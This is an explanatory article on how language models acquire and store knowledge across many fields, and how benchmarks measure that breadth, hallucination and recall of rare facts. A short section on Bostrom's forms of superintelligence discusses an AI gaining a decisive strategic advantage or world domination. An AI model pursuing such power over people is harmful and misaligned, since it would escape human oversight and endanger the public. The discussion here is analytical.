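# Breadth of knowledge as a superhuman advantage of language models

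## What does it mean for a model to know more than any person?

Breadth of knowledge is the number of fields in which a system can recall and use material at an expert's level. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have more of it than any person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, notes that leading AI systems pass professional licensing exams in both law and medicine, and answer PhD-level science questions about as well as specialists do. A few people have qualified as both doctors and lawyers, but nobody has done the equivalent across every university department, because a working life is too short to learn more than a few fields well.

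"More than any person" is a weaker claim than it may sound. It compares a model with one human at a time, and humanity as a whole is a much tougher opponent. Somebody already knew nearly everything in the text that a model learns from. And learning to predict that text gives a model no push towards facts that nobody has: the genome of the next pandemic virus is on no web page, so a model can predict web pages perfectly well without it. (Models can also work out things that no one knew before, but then they are reasoning from their knowledge, which is a different ability.)

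For practical purposes, a model knows a fact if it reliably gives the fact when a question calls for it and can use it to answer other questions. The advantage doesn't depend on whether the model understands or believes anything, which is a separate dispute.

### How a language model comes to know things

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a number attached. Layers of simple connected units transform these numbers step by step, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that could follow. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The predictions depend on the strengths of the connections between units. These strengths are adjustable numbers called weights, and Kimi K3, the largest leading model that anyone could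 download as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them.

Training sets the network's weights. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless. An algorithm compares the network's prediction for the next token in a passage with the actual token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. It repeats this on an enormous quantity of text. Suppose one passage reads "the usual antidote to the blood thinner heparin is" and the next word is "protamine". A network that has learned only English grammar will predict some noun, but one whose weights somehow encode the link between heparin and protamine will do better, so training favours weights that encode it. The same applies to a line from a judgment on contract law or a step in a proof.

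A medical student can't use the same five years to study law, but a single training run covers both subjects, along with every other subject people have written a lot about. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights after training, without looking anything up.

Language models learn from far more text than a person could ever read. Someone who read day and night at 250 words a minute would get through about 130 million words in a year. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from something like 500 billion words, which would take that reader roughly 3,800 years, and later models have used more. People do learn much more from each word. A child may have heard only 100 million words by the age of ten, yet speaks fluently. The model's breadth comes from the amount of text it learns from, not from learning more efficiently.

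Developers call this long first stage pre-training. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using smaller sets of examples and rewards for good outputs, so that the model answers questions instead of continuing a document. For mathematics and code, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct.

Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering, which takes more computing power per question. Ordinary models start answering at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. The model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube", then explained away the fact that sugar is white. The reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and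 settled on coffee. Presumably both models had learned the facts about coffee that the riddle needs, but the extra steps let the reasoning model compare candidates before it answered.

An agent can also act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt as it works through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, do things on the web or delegate work to other agents. It is usually a language model plus software that connects the model to tools, such as a browser and a store of notes.

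Tools make it harder to tell what a model knows. An agent can use retrieval, which means searching for documents and adding them to the model's input. When it answers an obscure question correctly, the answer may have come from its weights, from a web page it just found, or from both. Testing a model without tools and having it answer immediately gives a cleaner measure of parametric knowledge, which is the knowledge stored in its weights. An agent is still more useful to someone who only wants the right answer.

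### Four things people call breadth

People who credit language models with "breadth" may mean any of four things, which an invented case helps to distinguish. A radiologist tells a woman that her scan is clear. Nine months later, another doctor finds a tumour that was already visible on the old scan. Prompt treatment would have given her a 40 per cent chance of surviving ten years, but the delay has reduced that to 25 per cent. Does she have a claim against the hospital?

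Some of what she needs is recall of facts from several fields: survival rates for this tumour at each stage, how often radiologists miss one like it, and what the law counts as negligence. Applying methods from several fields is harder. Estimating the figures of 40 and 25 per cent means using studies of other patients to separate the harm caused by delay from the effect of some tumours being fast-growing from the start. That takes a statistician's skill, which many people who could define every term in such a study don't have.

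Combining fields is different from knowing each one separately. Many courts ask whether the mistake more probably than not caused the harm. Even with a correct diagnosis, the woman's chance of surviving ten years was below half, so she would probably not have lived that long anyway. Her claim for the lost years may therefore fail, although the radiologist was careless and the mistake reduced her chance by 15 percentage points. Some courts will compensate for the lost chance itself, which changes the answer. An oncologist sees nothing special about the difference between 49 and 51 per cent, and a lawyer has no particular reason to know whether the survival rate for this tumour is above or below half. Someone has to compare that rate with the legal threshold to find the answer.

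If the hospital wanted the same review for 20,000 old scans, no specialist could get through them, but a few thousand copies of a model could. This is an advantage in breadth of coverage, the number of problems a system can attempt, which depends on copies and computing power as well as knowledge. Breadth of knowledge includes recalling facts, applying methods and combining fields. Running more copies doesn't increase it, because they all have the same weights.

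Three advisers could help with the single case. The oncologist has treated hundreds of patients, can examine this one, and may notice that the textbook survival figures don't fit her. A generalist, such as a doctor who later retrained as a lawyer, will quickly see how the medical and legal questions are connected and will know whom to call about the details, but her oncology may be ten years out of date. A model can recall the details of the medicine, the law and the statistics at something like an expert's level, and combine them in one answer in a minute or so. But it has not examined the patient or seen the hospital's internal emails. It may also cite a court judgment that does not exist, because language models still sometimes produce false statements in the same confident prose as true ones (known as "hallucination").

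Breadth of knowledge is easily confused with coverage, the number of problems a system can attempt. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Terence Tao (2026), Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said of AIs that "they excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth". He was talking mainly about coverage. Patel had just described setting a million copies of a system to work on a million problems, and Tao went on to propose that mathematicians draw up very broad classes of problems for AI to work through. He said that in systematic tests on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, AI tools had a success rate of perhaps 1 or 2 per cent on any given problem. That is low for someone who cares about one problem, but 2 per cent of a thousand problems is twenty solutions, and in principle a system that knew no subject except mathematics could find them.

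### Breadth against depth

Depth is the ability to work through a hard problem in one field over many steps, including steps that need a new idea. Each step builds on the one before, so an early mistake spoils everything after it. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and nothing catches its errors, a ten-step argument is sound about 90 per cent of the time, and a 200-step argument about 13 per cent. Knowing more fields does not by itself improve those odds, but checking the work does.

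A separate obstacle is that some problems require a new idea. Tao told Patel that in the papers that reach the top mathematics journals, existing methods typically solve about 80 per cent of the problem, and the remaining 20 per cent stays unsolved until someone invents a technique for it. With perfect knowledge of every existing method, you would solve the 80 per cent, and perhaps some of the rest if the missing technique already existed in another field under another name.

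People have limited time to learn, so breadth of knowledge competes with depth. Tao pointed out that humans also differ from one another in this respect, using the old image of the hedgehog, who knows one thing very well, and the fox, who knows a little about everything. He counts himself a fox, which suggests that a person can have some of both. Breadth and depth compete much less directly in a language model, because pre-training supplies most of the wide knowledge and developers can then train the same model to produce longer and more reliable chains of reasoning.

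Language models can now be both broad and deep, at least in mathematics, where a proof can settle whether an answer is right. For several years, "broad but shallow" was a fair description of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops before December 2025, still listed mathematics and science problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not solve. In March 2026, Tao said he had not yet seen AI tools get past the point where all the known techniques fail. Later that year, AI systems proved major results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. It is less clear how much the systems' breadth contributed to those proofs.

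### Where breadth fits among the forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known classification of the ways a machine might outdo people. He uses "superintelligence" for intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains, and he distinguishes three forms of it.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. Companies and academic disciplines are much weaker systems of the same kind. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and smarter by a margin at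 least as large as the one between people and chimpanzees.

Bostrom's list of forms of superintelligence does not include breadth. The omission proves little, since he says there are many ways to divide them. His separate list of the advantages of digital minds comes closer, with larger storage and the sharing of memories between copies. He says collective superintelligence has an advantage in tasks that demand many different perspectives and skill sets, which was a natural view in 2014, when combining many skill sets took many people. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5*, notes for a reading group on the book, already questioned this. Grace wrote that groups often do well because their members know different things, but that it seems wrong to credit this to collectives in general, since a single fast system could also take varied approaches at different times.

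A language model is close to the case Grace had in mind. To illustrate, a woman might think at normal speed, work alone and be about as clever as a good professor, but have mastered every subject the university teaches. It would be odd to call her abilities ordinary, even though no single thought of hers is beyond her colleagues. Is her breadth an advantage in its own right, or does it reduce to one of Bostrom's three forms, perhaps because she is equivalent to a committee of specialists?

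The other question is how much of an advantage such breadth gives. The most extreme case is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that could have brought world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The bar is also very high, and an AI that destroyed most of humanity and itself in the same attack would not have met it.

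*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that strong superiority over humans on only one or two dimensions, such as speed of thought, freedom from sleep, copying or better cognition, may suffice for a decisive advantage. It isn't obvious that breadth of knowledge is another such dimension. Someone who had mastered every subject might end up running the country, or might end up as a colleague whom everyone consults. How much power broad knowledge would give an AI system, or the people who use one, depends on what that knowledge adds to existing search engines, specialists and forecasters.

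## How broad and how reliable is the knowledge of current models?

Researchers usually measure a model's breadth of knowledge with an exam in many subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, the exam that later ones followed. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the humanities, social sciences, natural sciences and other areas such as medicine. University students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The score is the percentage of right answers. Each question has four options, so random guessing earns about 25 per cent.

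Crowd workers with no special training averaged about 35 per cent on the test. Nobody is an expert in all 57 subjects, so the test's makers estimated an expert score of about 90 per cent. They used the 95th-percentile mark on each real exam that had supplied questions, and made an educated guess where they had no such figure. The estimate therefore represents a hypothetical team, in which a strong medical student answers the medical questions and a strong law student answers the legal ones.

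Suppose a woman has mastered three of the 57 subjects on such a test and scores 90 per cent in each. In the other 54 she scores 35 per cent, the same as the crowd workers. Her average is (3 × 90 + 54 × 35) / 57, or about 38 per cent, which is only three points above the untrained crowd workers. A model that scores 90 per cent in every subject beats her by 52 points, yet it may be no better than she is in the subjects she has studied. Nineteen people like her, each with a different three subjects, would together match the model. Most of its lead over her comes from the number of subjects the test-makers chose to include.

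The average can also hide gaps in a model's knowledge. A model that averages 90 per cent could have scored 90 in all 57 subjects, or 100 in 50 of them and less than 20 in the other seven. The scores for separate subjects therefore matter more than the average for judging breadth.

By early 2025 the leading models were scoring above 90 per cent on MMLU, so the test could no longer separate them well. Test-makers responded with more subjects and harder questions. *SuperGPQA* (2025) covers 285 graduate disciplines, including parts of agriculture and light industry that earlier tests mostly ignored. Its 26,529 multiple-choice questions usually have about ten options, so guessing earns roughly 10 per cent. More than 80 expert annotators worked on it, using language models' answers to help find trivial or ambiguous questions. The best model at the time, DeepSeek-R1, scored about 62 per cent.

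*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes 2,500 questions meant to be as hard as a test with fixed answers could be. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, organised the project. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions on over 100 subjects, competing for a share of $500,000. The questions are either multiple-choice or need a short written answer. The organisers wanted questions that a quick web search would not settle, and Scale AI describes how they removed searchable ones even after publication. The leading models of early 2025 scored roughly 9 per cent. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's deep research, an agent that can search the web, scored 26.6 per cent.

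Scores have risen a long way since. The organisers have produced a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, runs it without tools. In the firm's results of 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 68 per cent. By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead, with GPT-6.2 Astra second. (These figures aren't directly comparable with scores on the full exam, because the questions differ.)

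HLE-Diamond has 500 questions that mainly test reasoning and 500 that mainly test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78 per cent on reasoning, but only 58 and 50 per cent on knowledge. If models were still broad but shallow, they would probably do better on the knowledge questions. The scores show that leading models still lack a good deal of specialist knowledge. The gap doesn't prove that reasoning has overtaken recall, because the two halves may not be equally hard.

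AA-Omniscience, the fourth test, is the closest to a pure measure of parametric knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it for Artificial Analysis in *AA-Omniscience*, with questions drawn from academic and industry sources. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Models answer without tools or multiple-choice options. Another language model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the beginning of November 2026, at 68 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led later that month.

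Neither test has a good human comparison. Whoever wrote a question on Humanity's Last Exam could answer it, but another specialist in the same field might well have failed. Without scores from specialists working in their own fields, it is hard to say whether 58 per cent on the knowledge questions is above or below expert level. It seems safe to say that the best models can recall a large share of the specialist material in every broad area the tests cover, and that no human could come close across the whole set.

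### Knowing a lot and guessing often

Someone who consults a model also needs to know when it is wrong. Humanity's Last Exam asked each model to state its confidence along with its answer. Most models did very badly in the early results, with calibration errors above 70 per cent. A model would have roughly that error if it were 80 per cent sure of its answers but right only about 10 per cent of the time.

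AA-Omniscience measures the problem more directly, because a model may decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is

incorrect answers / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A rate of 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false.

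Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates for October 2026 of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Sol at 55 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 per cent. Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so it knows more than almost any other model, but it still guesses on most of the questions it can't answer.

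Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model at the start of November, shows the same pattern. AA-Omniscience's net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Fable 5.1 had 68 per cent accuracy and a net score of 46, so it must have got 68 of every hundred questions right and 22 wrong. It declined or only partly answered the other ten, so its hallucination rate was about 69 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent, which together imply about 59 right answers and about five wrong ones per hundred questions. Fable 5.1 therefore answered about 27 more questions per hundred than Carbon, giving about nine more right answers and 17 more wrong ones.

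Excluding partial answers, about one in four of Fable 5.1's answers was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's. Which model is better depends on whether anyone will check the answers. A researcher looking for leads might prefer Fable 5.1, since she can discard the bad ones, but a patient who can't tell a good answer from a bad one should prefer Carbon.

A model that knows a lot can still guess often, because recalling a fact and noticing that one doesn't know it are different abilities, and training can improve the first without the second. Scoring rules also affect how often a model guesses. MMLU doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a guess is always at least as good as a blank. The same is true of any training reward that counts only correct answers. Under the AA-Omniscience net score, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average,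 which is positive only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Developers will therefore train a model differently depending on whether they want high accuracy or a high net score.

Results from OpenAI's models suggest that developers can change how much a model guesses without reducing its knowledge. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92 per cent. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in September and found a rate of 51 per cent, with no loss of accuracy. The rate rose again to 59 per cent in the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

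A low hallucination rate does not prove that a model knows much, however. In a September 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. A model can achieve that by declining nearly every question. As a model improves, the questions it still fails on are harder, so its rate can stay high while the number of errors falls. At a constant rate of 60 per cent, a model that improved from 40 right answers in a hundred to 80 would cut its wrong answers from 36 to 12.

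When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the top accuracy, at 39 per cent. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent, which means that it gave about 49 wrong answers and 39 right ones for every hundred questions. Gemini 3 Pro was released within days and did better, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a positive net score and that the best of them reached 13. A year later the best score was 54. The question set has since changed, but models score about two points lower on the new version on average, so easier questions don't explain the rise.

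### The same question more than once

Most of these scores come from a single attempt at each question. A model that answers a question correctly once might fail on another attempt or when the question is worded differently, and an average over thousands of questions doesn't show this.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with tasks that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 tasks come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers gave them to 18 models and compared how often a model was right on one try, whether it could solve a task in each group if it had several tries, and whether it was right consistently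 across repeated tries and variants.

The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. They succeeded in every group when allowed several tries, but passed an average of only 85.8 per cent of the groups when they had to be consistent. Since the models could do the tasks, they failed the other 14 per cent or so because of unreliability rather than a lack of ability. Across all 18 models, the gap between the best and the consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

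This may not fully carry over to expert knowledge, since pictures caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and a model that miscounts mugs may still recall contract law well. The researchers also kept only tasks on which at least one of five models had failed during the design stage and on which a failure would look absurd, so the results are a poor guide to how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Still, the gap is not specific to easy tasks. A lawyer who asks a model the same question in two forms and gets two different answers has the same problem, and neither HLE-Diamond nor AA-Omniscience would reveal it, because Artificial Analysis runs each of their questions only once.

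A model can also be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first for consistency, passing 92.4 per cent of the groups. Yet the same model guesses on 59 per cent of the factual questions it can't answer correctly.

### What exam questions miss

The most familiar worry about such tests is contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the exam questions. The data can include the facts being tested, such as that protamine is the antidote to heparin, because that is how a model learns them. But a model trained on a question together with its answer may be able to reproduce the answer without being able to use the fact anywhere else. MMLU is badly exposed because its questions came from the open web. The 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam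 are also public, although the organisers kept a separate private set.

Artificial Analysis keeps most of the AA-Omniscience questions private and publishes a sample. In October 2026, it found that the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. This is not strong evidence against contamination, because the firm had chosen the public questions so that scores would match, and had released them too recently for the models to have trained on them. The comparison will become informative if later models do better on the public questions than on the private ones.

 

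A bigger limitation is that Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that existing models could already answer. Neither the early scores of 9 per cent nor today's 68 per cent therefore measures the share of expert knowledge that models have. The exam is also weighted towards mathematics, which makes up 41 per cent of the full set (University of Sydney, 2026), so a model could raise its score a long way by improving in that field alone.

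Test-makers also need answers that they can mark quickly, so each question on the exam has a single, unambiguous answer that is easy to verify. This excludes much of what experts do. There is no agreed short answer to whether the woman with the missed tumour should sue the hospital, or to why a particular war began. A few tests are closer to experts' actual work. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that come up in the laboratory, and forecasting contests score predictions about future events.

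Even a perfect score on recall would not show that a model can use its knowledge. The exam's creators acknowledge this, writing in a passage quoted by the University of Sydney that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". Results on practical work support this view. GDP.pdf, for instance, consists of tasks based on long professional documents, and in October 2026 the best model met every marking criterion in only 33 per cent of its attempts, according to Artificial Analysis.

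Percentages from different tests are hard to compare because one test may be harder, so rankings are more informative. Gemini 4 Carbon led the knowledge tests HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience when it came out in late October. But on AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects lasting several weeks, Artificial Analysis rated it 1609, below Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1678, which had scored only 37 per cent on HLE-Diamond. Part of the explanation may be that AA-Briefcase supplies thousands of source files, so a model that starts out knowing less can read what it needs.

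## How does a model store so much, and why is the knowledge uneven?

Storing a fact, such as the link between heparin and protamine, improves a network's predictions, and researchers can measure the improvement in bits. A network's loss on a token is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a passage gives the year in which a university opened. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the last 500 years has a loss of about 9 bits. Better reasoning won't reduce this loss much, because nothing else in the passage implies the exact year. The weights have to encode it. Li (2026) uses founding years in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* to argue that a fact nobody could work out takes up a minimum amount of storage, however good the network's design.

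Most large language models are transformers, networks in which each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions in the text. In "the usual antidote to the blood thinner heparin is", for example, it brings information about "antidote" and "heparin" to the last position. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, and researchers often describe it as a key-value memory. One set of weights detects learned patterns (the keys). When a pattern matches, a second set adds a signal (the value) that makes particular tokens more likely, in this case "protamine".

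*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) notes that several analyses have traced stored associations to the feed-forward layers, and Li cites work that located and edited individual facts there. But in *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained some transformers without feed-forward layers, and with enough training these stored nearly as much per weight as standard ones. Facts therefore seem to usually end up in the feed-forward layers, but a network can store them elsewhere.

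### How much fits in each weight

Allen-Zhu and Li used invented people to measure how much knowledge a model stores, because it is hard to say how many bits of knowledge a web page contains. Each person had a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A program wrote biographies for up to 20 million of them, choosing among 50 sentence templates for each attribute. Because the attributes were random, their information content is easy to calculate. A choice among 200 birth cities contains log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and the five attributes other than the name total about 47 bits per person. They trained models of many sizes from scratch on these biographies, then used each model's accuracy to calculate the least information it must have stored.

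Models of different sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter (another word for a weight) when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At best, then, an invented person takes up about 23 parameters. With further training, the models could answer questions about the biographies, not just recite them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, though that relies on their guess that those texts contain less than about 0.7 bits of knowledge per word.

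Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings of tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so a model could only predict a string by remembering it. They measured how much a trained model had stored about a string by how much the model helped to compress it. In ordinary text, a model may predict some content without having memorised it, such as the value of 2¹⁰⁰, which it can calculate, so they subtracted whatever a model could predict from general patterns. On real text, their models memorised particular passages until they reached capacity, and then relied more on general patterns.

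The tasks probably explain part of the difference between 2 and 3.6 bits. A model only has to continue a random string, but it has to produce a birthday after any of 50 differently worded sentences.

Tests in 2026 disagree somewhat. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the random-data method to its own small transformers and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) used random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the smallest model that could get every fact right after seeing each one up to 40,000 times. Counting all the parameters, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits each at the six largest dataset sizes, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. They also report that a model needs to become only slightly wider to hold many more facts, but this leaves out the embedding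 table, which holds the numbers that represent each token. Every entity in their data had its own token, so the table grew along with the facts, and in the largest test it made up 99 per cent of the model. That test used 49,920 facts and a model of roughly 320,000 parameters, which is far smaller than a leading model.

### A trillion weights and a human memory

At two bits per parameter, a reasonable working figure, a model with a trillion parameters (Kimi K3 has almost three times as many) could hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. That is about 2,000 times what an adult brain stores, according to an estimate of about one billion bits that Bostrom cites in a passage of *Superintelligence* reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

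The human estimate comes from a 1986 paper by the psychologist Thomas Landauer. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains the method. Landauer pooled experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true/false or multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would count. To allow for guessing, he often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. Then he divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying. The result was about two bits per second for every kind of material, which adds up to somewhat over a billion bits in a lifetime. At that rate, a person would need about 32,000 years to take in 2 trillion bits.

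Two trillion bits is the most that a model could hold after ideal training, while Landauer estimated how much people actually retain. He stressed this difference in the title of a later reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (Landauer, 1988). He also left out skills such as riding a bicycle. Estimates based on the number of synapses in the brain are far higher. The brain has somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and if each stored two bits, it would hold 10 to 1,000 times as much as the model. Merkle distrusts such figures because the brain is highly redundant and nobody knows how many synapses contribute to memory.

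The model probably does hold more facts that someone could be tested on than a person does. Merkle thinks Landauer's estimate is accurate only to within a factor of ten. But even if people remember ten times as much as Landauer calculated, and training fills only a tenth of the model's capacity, the model would still hold 20 times as much as a person.

### Rare facts

Even with so much room, a model doesn't remember everything in its training text. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's chance of answering a factual question depends heavily on how many training documents contain the relevant information. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines this document count with model size in a single formula for factual recall.

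Each mention of a fact moves the weights slightly towards encoding it, and training on other text can move them back. A fact mentioned a million times is constantly reinforced, but one mentioned five times may be lost. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that rare facts interfere with one another in the weights and that training favours general rules, which help with far more text. When a rare fact is weakly encoded, the model tends to produce a common answer that sounds right.

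Low-quality training text reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of junk into every part of useful text, their models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge after 100 presentations of each fact than they did without the junk. After 1,000 presentations, they stored only 1.3 times less. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried marking the useful passages with a special token, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia. The models learned without being told that the marked passages were worth storing, and the loss at 100 presentations fell from 20-fold to twofold.

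Current models still have trouble with rare facts, but now often because they fail to recall facts they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to where the fact appeared and having it supply the rest. They tested recall by asking about the fact in four ways, without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, yet failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of them when answering immediately. Letting the models reason first reduced the failures to 11 or 12 per cent.

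Most failures on rare facts were failures of recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most visited. But it could immediately recall only 63 per cent of the rare facts it had stored, against 85 per cent of the popular ones. Reasoning improved recall more for rare facts than for popular ones. A passage of about a hundred words might help a model guess, so the storage figures could be slightly high, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

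Rare facts from Wikipedia are also a fairly easy test, because developers prize Wikipedia as training text. Li's 1,400 questions cover much more obscure facts. Some of the hardest name a computer scientist with only a few dozen citations and ask for the person's specialty and one piece of their work. The best models scored 22 to 28 per cent on the hardest level, partly by lucky guessing. Reasoning helped most at the middle levels and made no difference at the hardest, which suggests that the models had never stored most of the facts tested there. So Kandpal's result still holds, but the facts that models fail to store are now much more obscure.

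### Facts that work in one direction

A model may also learn a fact in only one direction, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues called the reversal curse. In a well-known example, which *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) repeats, a model can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is probably because training on a sentence that mentions Cruise first makes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" more likely to follow "Tom Cruise's mother", but doesn't make "Tom Cruise" more likely to follow "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Presumably few web pages mention Pfeiffer first.

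Developers can reduce the problem by training a model to fill in missing words anywhere in a sentence. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that this works only when the model has to predict both names during training, and that the network then seems to store the two directions as separate entries. Basareh and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. Facts that hold in both directions (if Ann is Bob's sibling, Bob is Ann's) could be stored in smaller models than the same number of unrelated facts, which means the two directions shared some storage. The saving appeared only after very thorough tuning, so ordinary training may not achieve it.

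The reversal curse has weakened in current models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, answering immediately, recalled 83 per cent of its stored facts in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. Reasoning cut the gap from nine points to two. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when they were multiple-choice. The researchers take this as evidence that models store the link in both directions and only have trouble retrieving it in reverse.

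A model that knows a fact in only one direction can sometimes still answer a question that asks for it in reverse. Suppose a question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of four options. A model that knows only where Oasis first played can still check each band and pick the one that fits. Reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the model list bands itself.

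### Does a bigger model know more?

As models get smaller, their factual knowledge declines much faster than their other abilities. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85 per cent of Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia facts, compared with 23 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter version. Li tested 93 downloadable models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to a model's score.

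Better training has not changed this. By one estimate, the number of parameters needed to reach a given score on general benchmarks halves every three and a half months. If the same were true of facts, Li's scores for models of a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month, but across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

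Li's test is biased towards large models. He sorted the questions by which of six progressively stronger models could answer them, and dropped any question that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This probably makes the relationship with size look tidier than it is, but it's harder to see how it would hide an improvement in newer small models.

If the trend continues, larger models will know more, but a 16-point gain takes ten times the parameters and ordinarily much more computing power. A mixture-of-experts model can have many more parameters without needing much more computing power per answer, because it has many alternative feed-forward blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such a model, using 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time, lost only a factor of 1.3 in storage capacity. In line with this, Li found that the total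 number of parameters in these models predicted factual recall better than the number in use.

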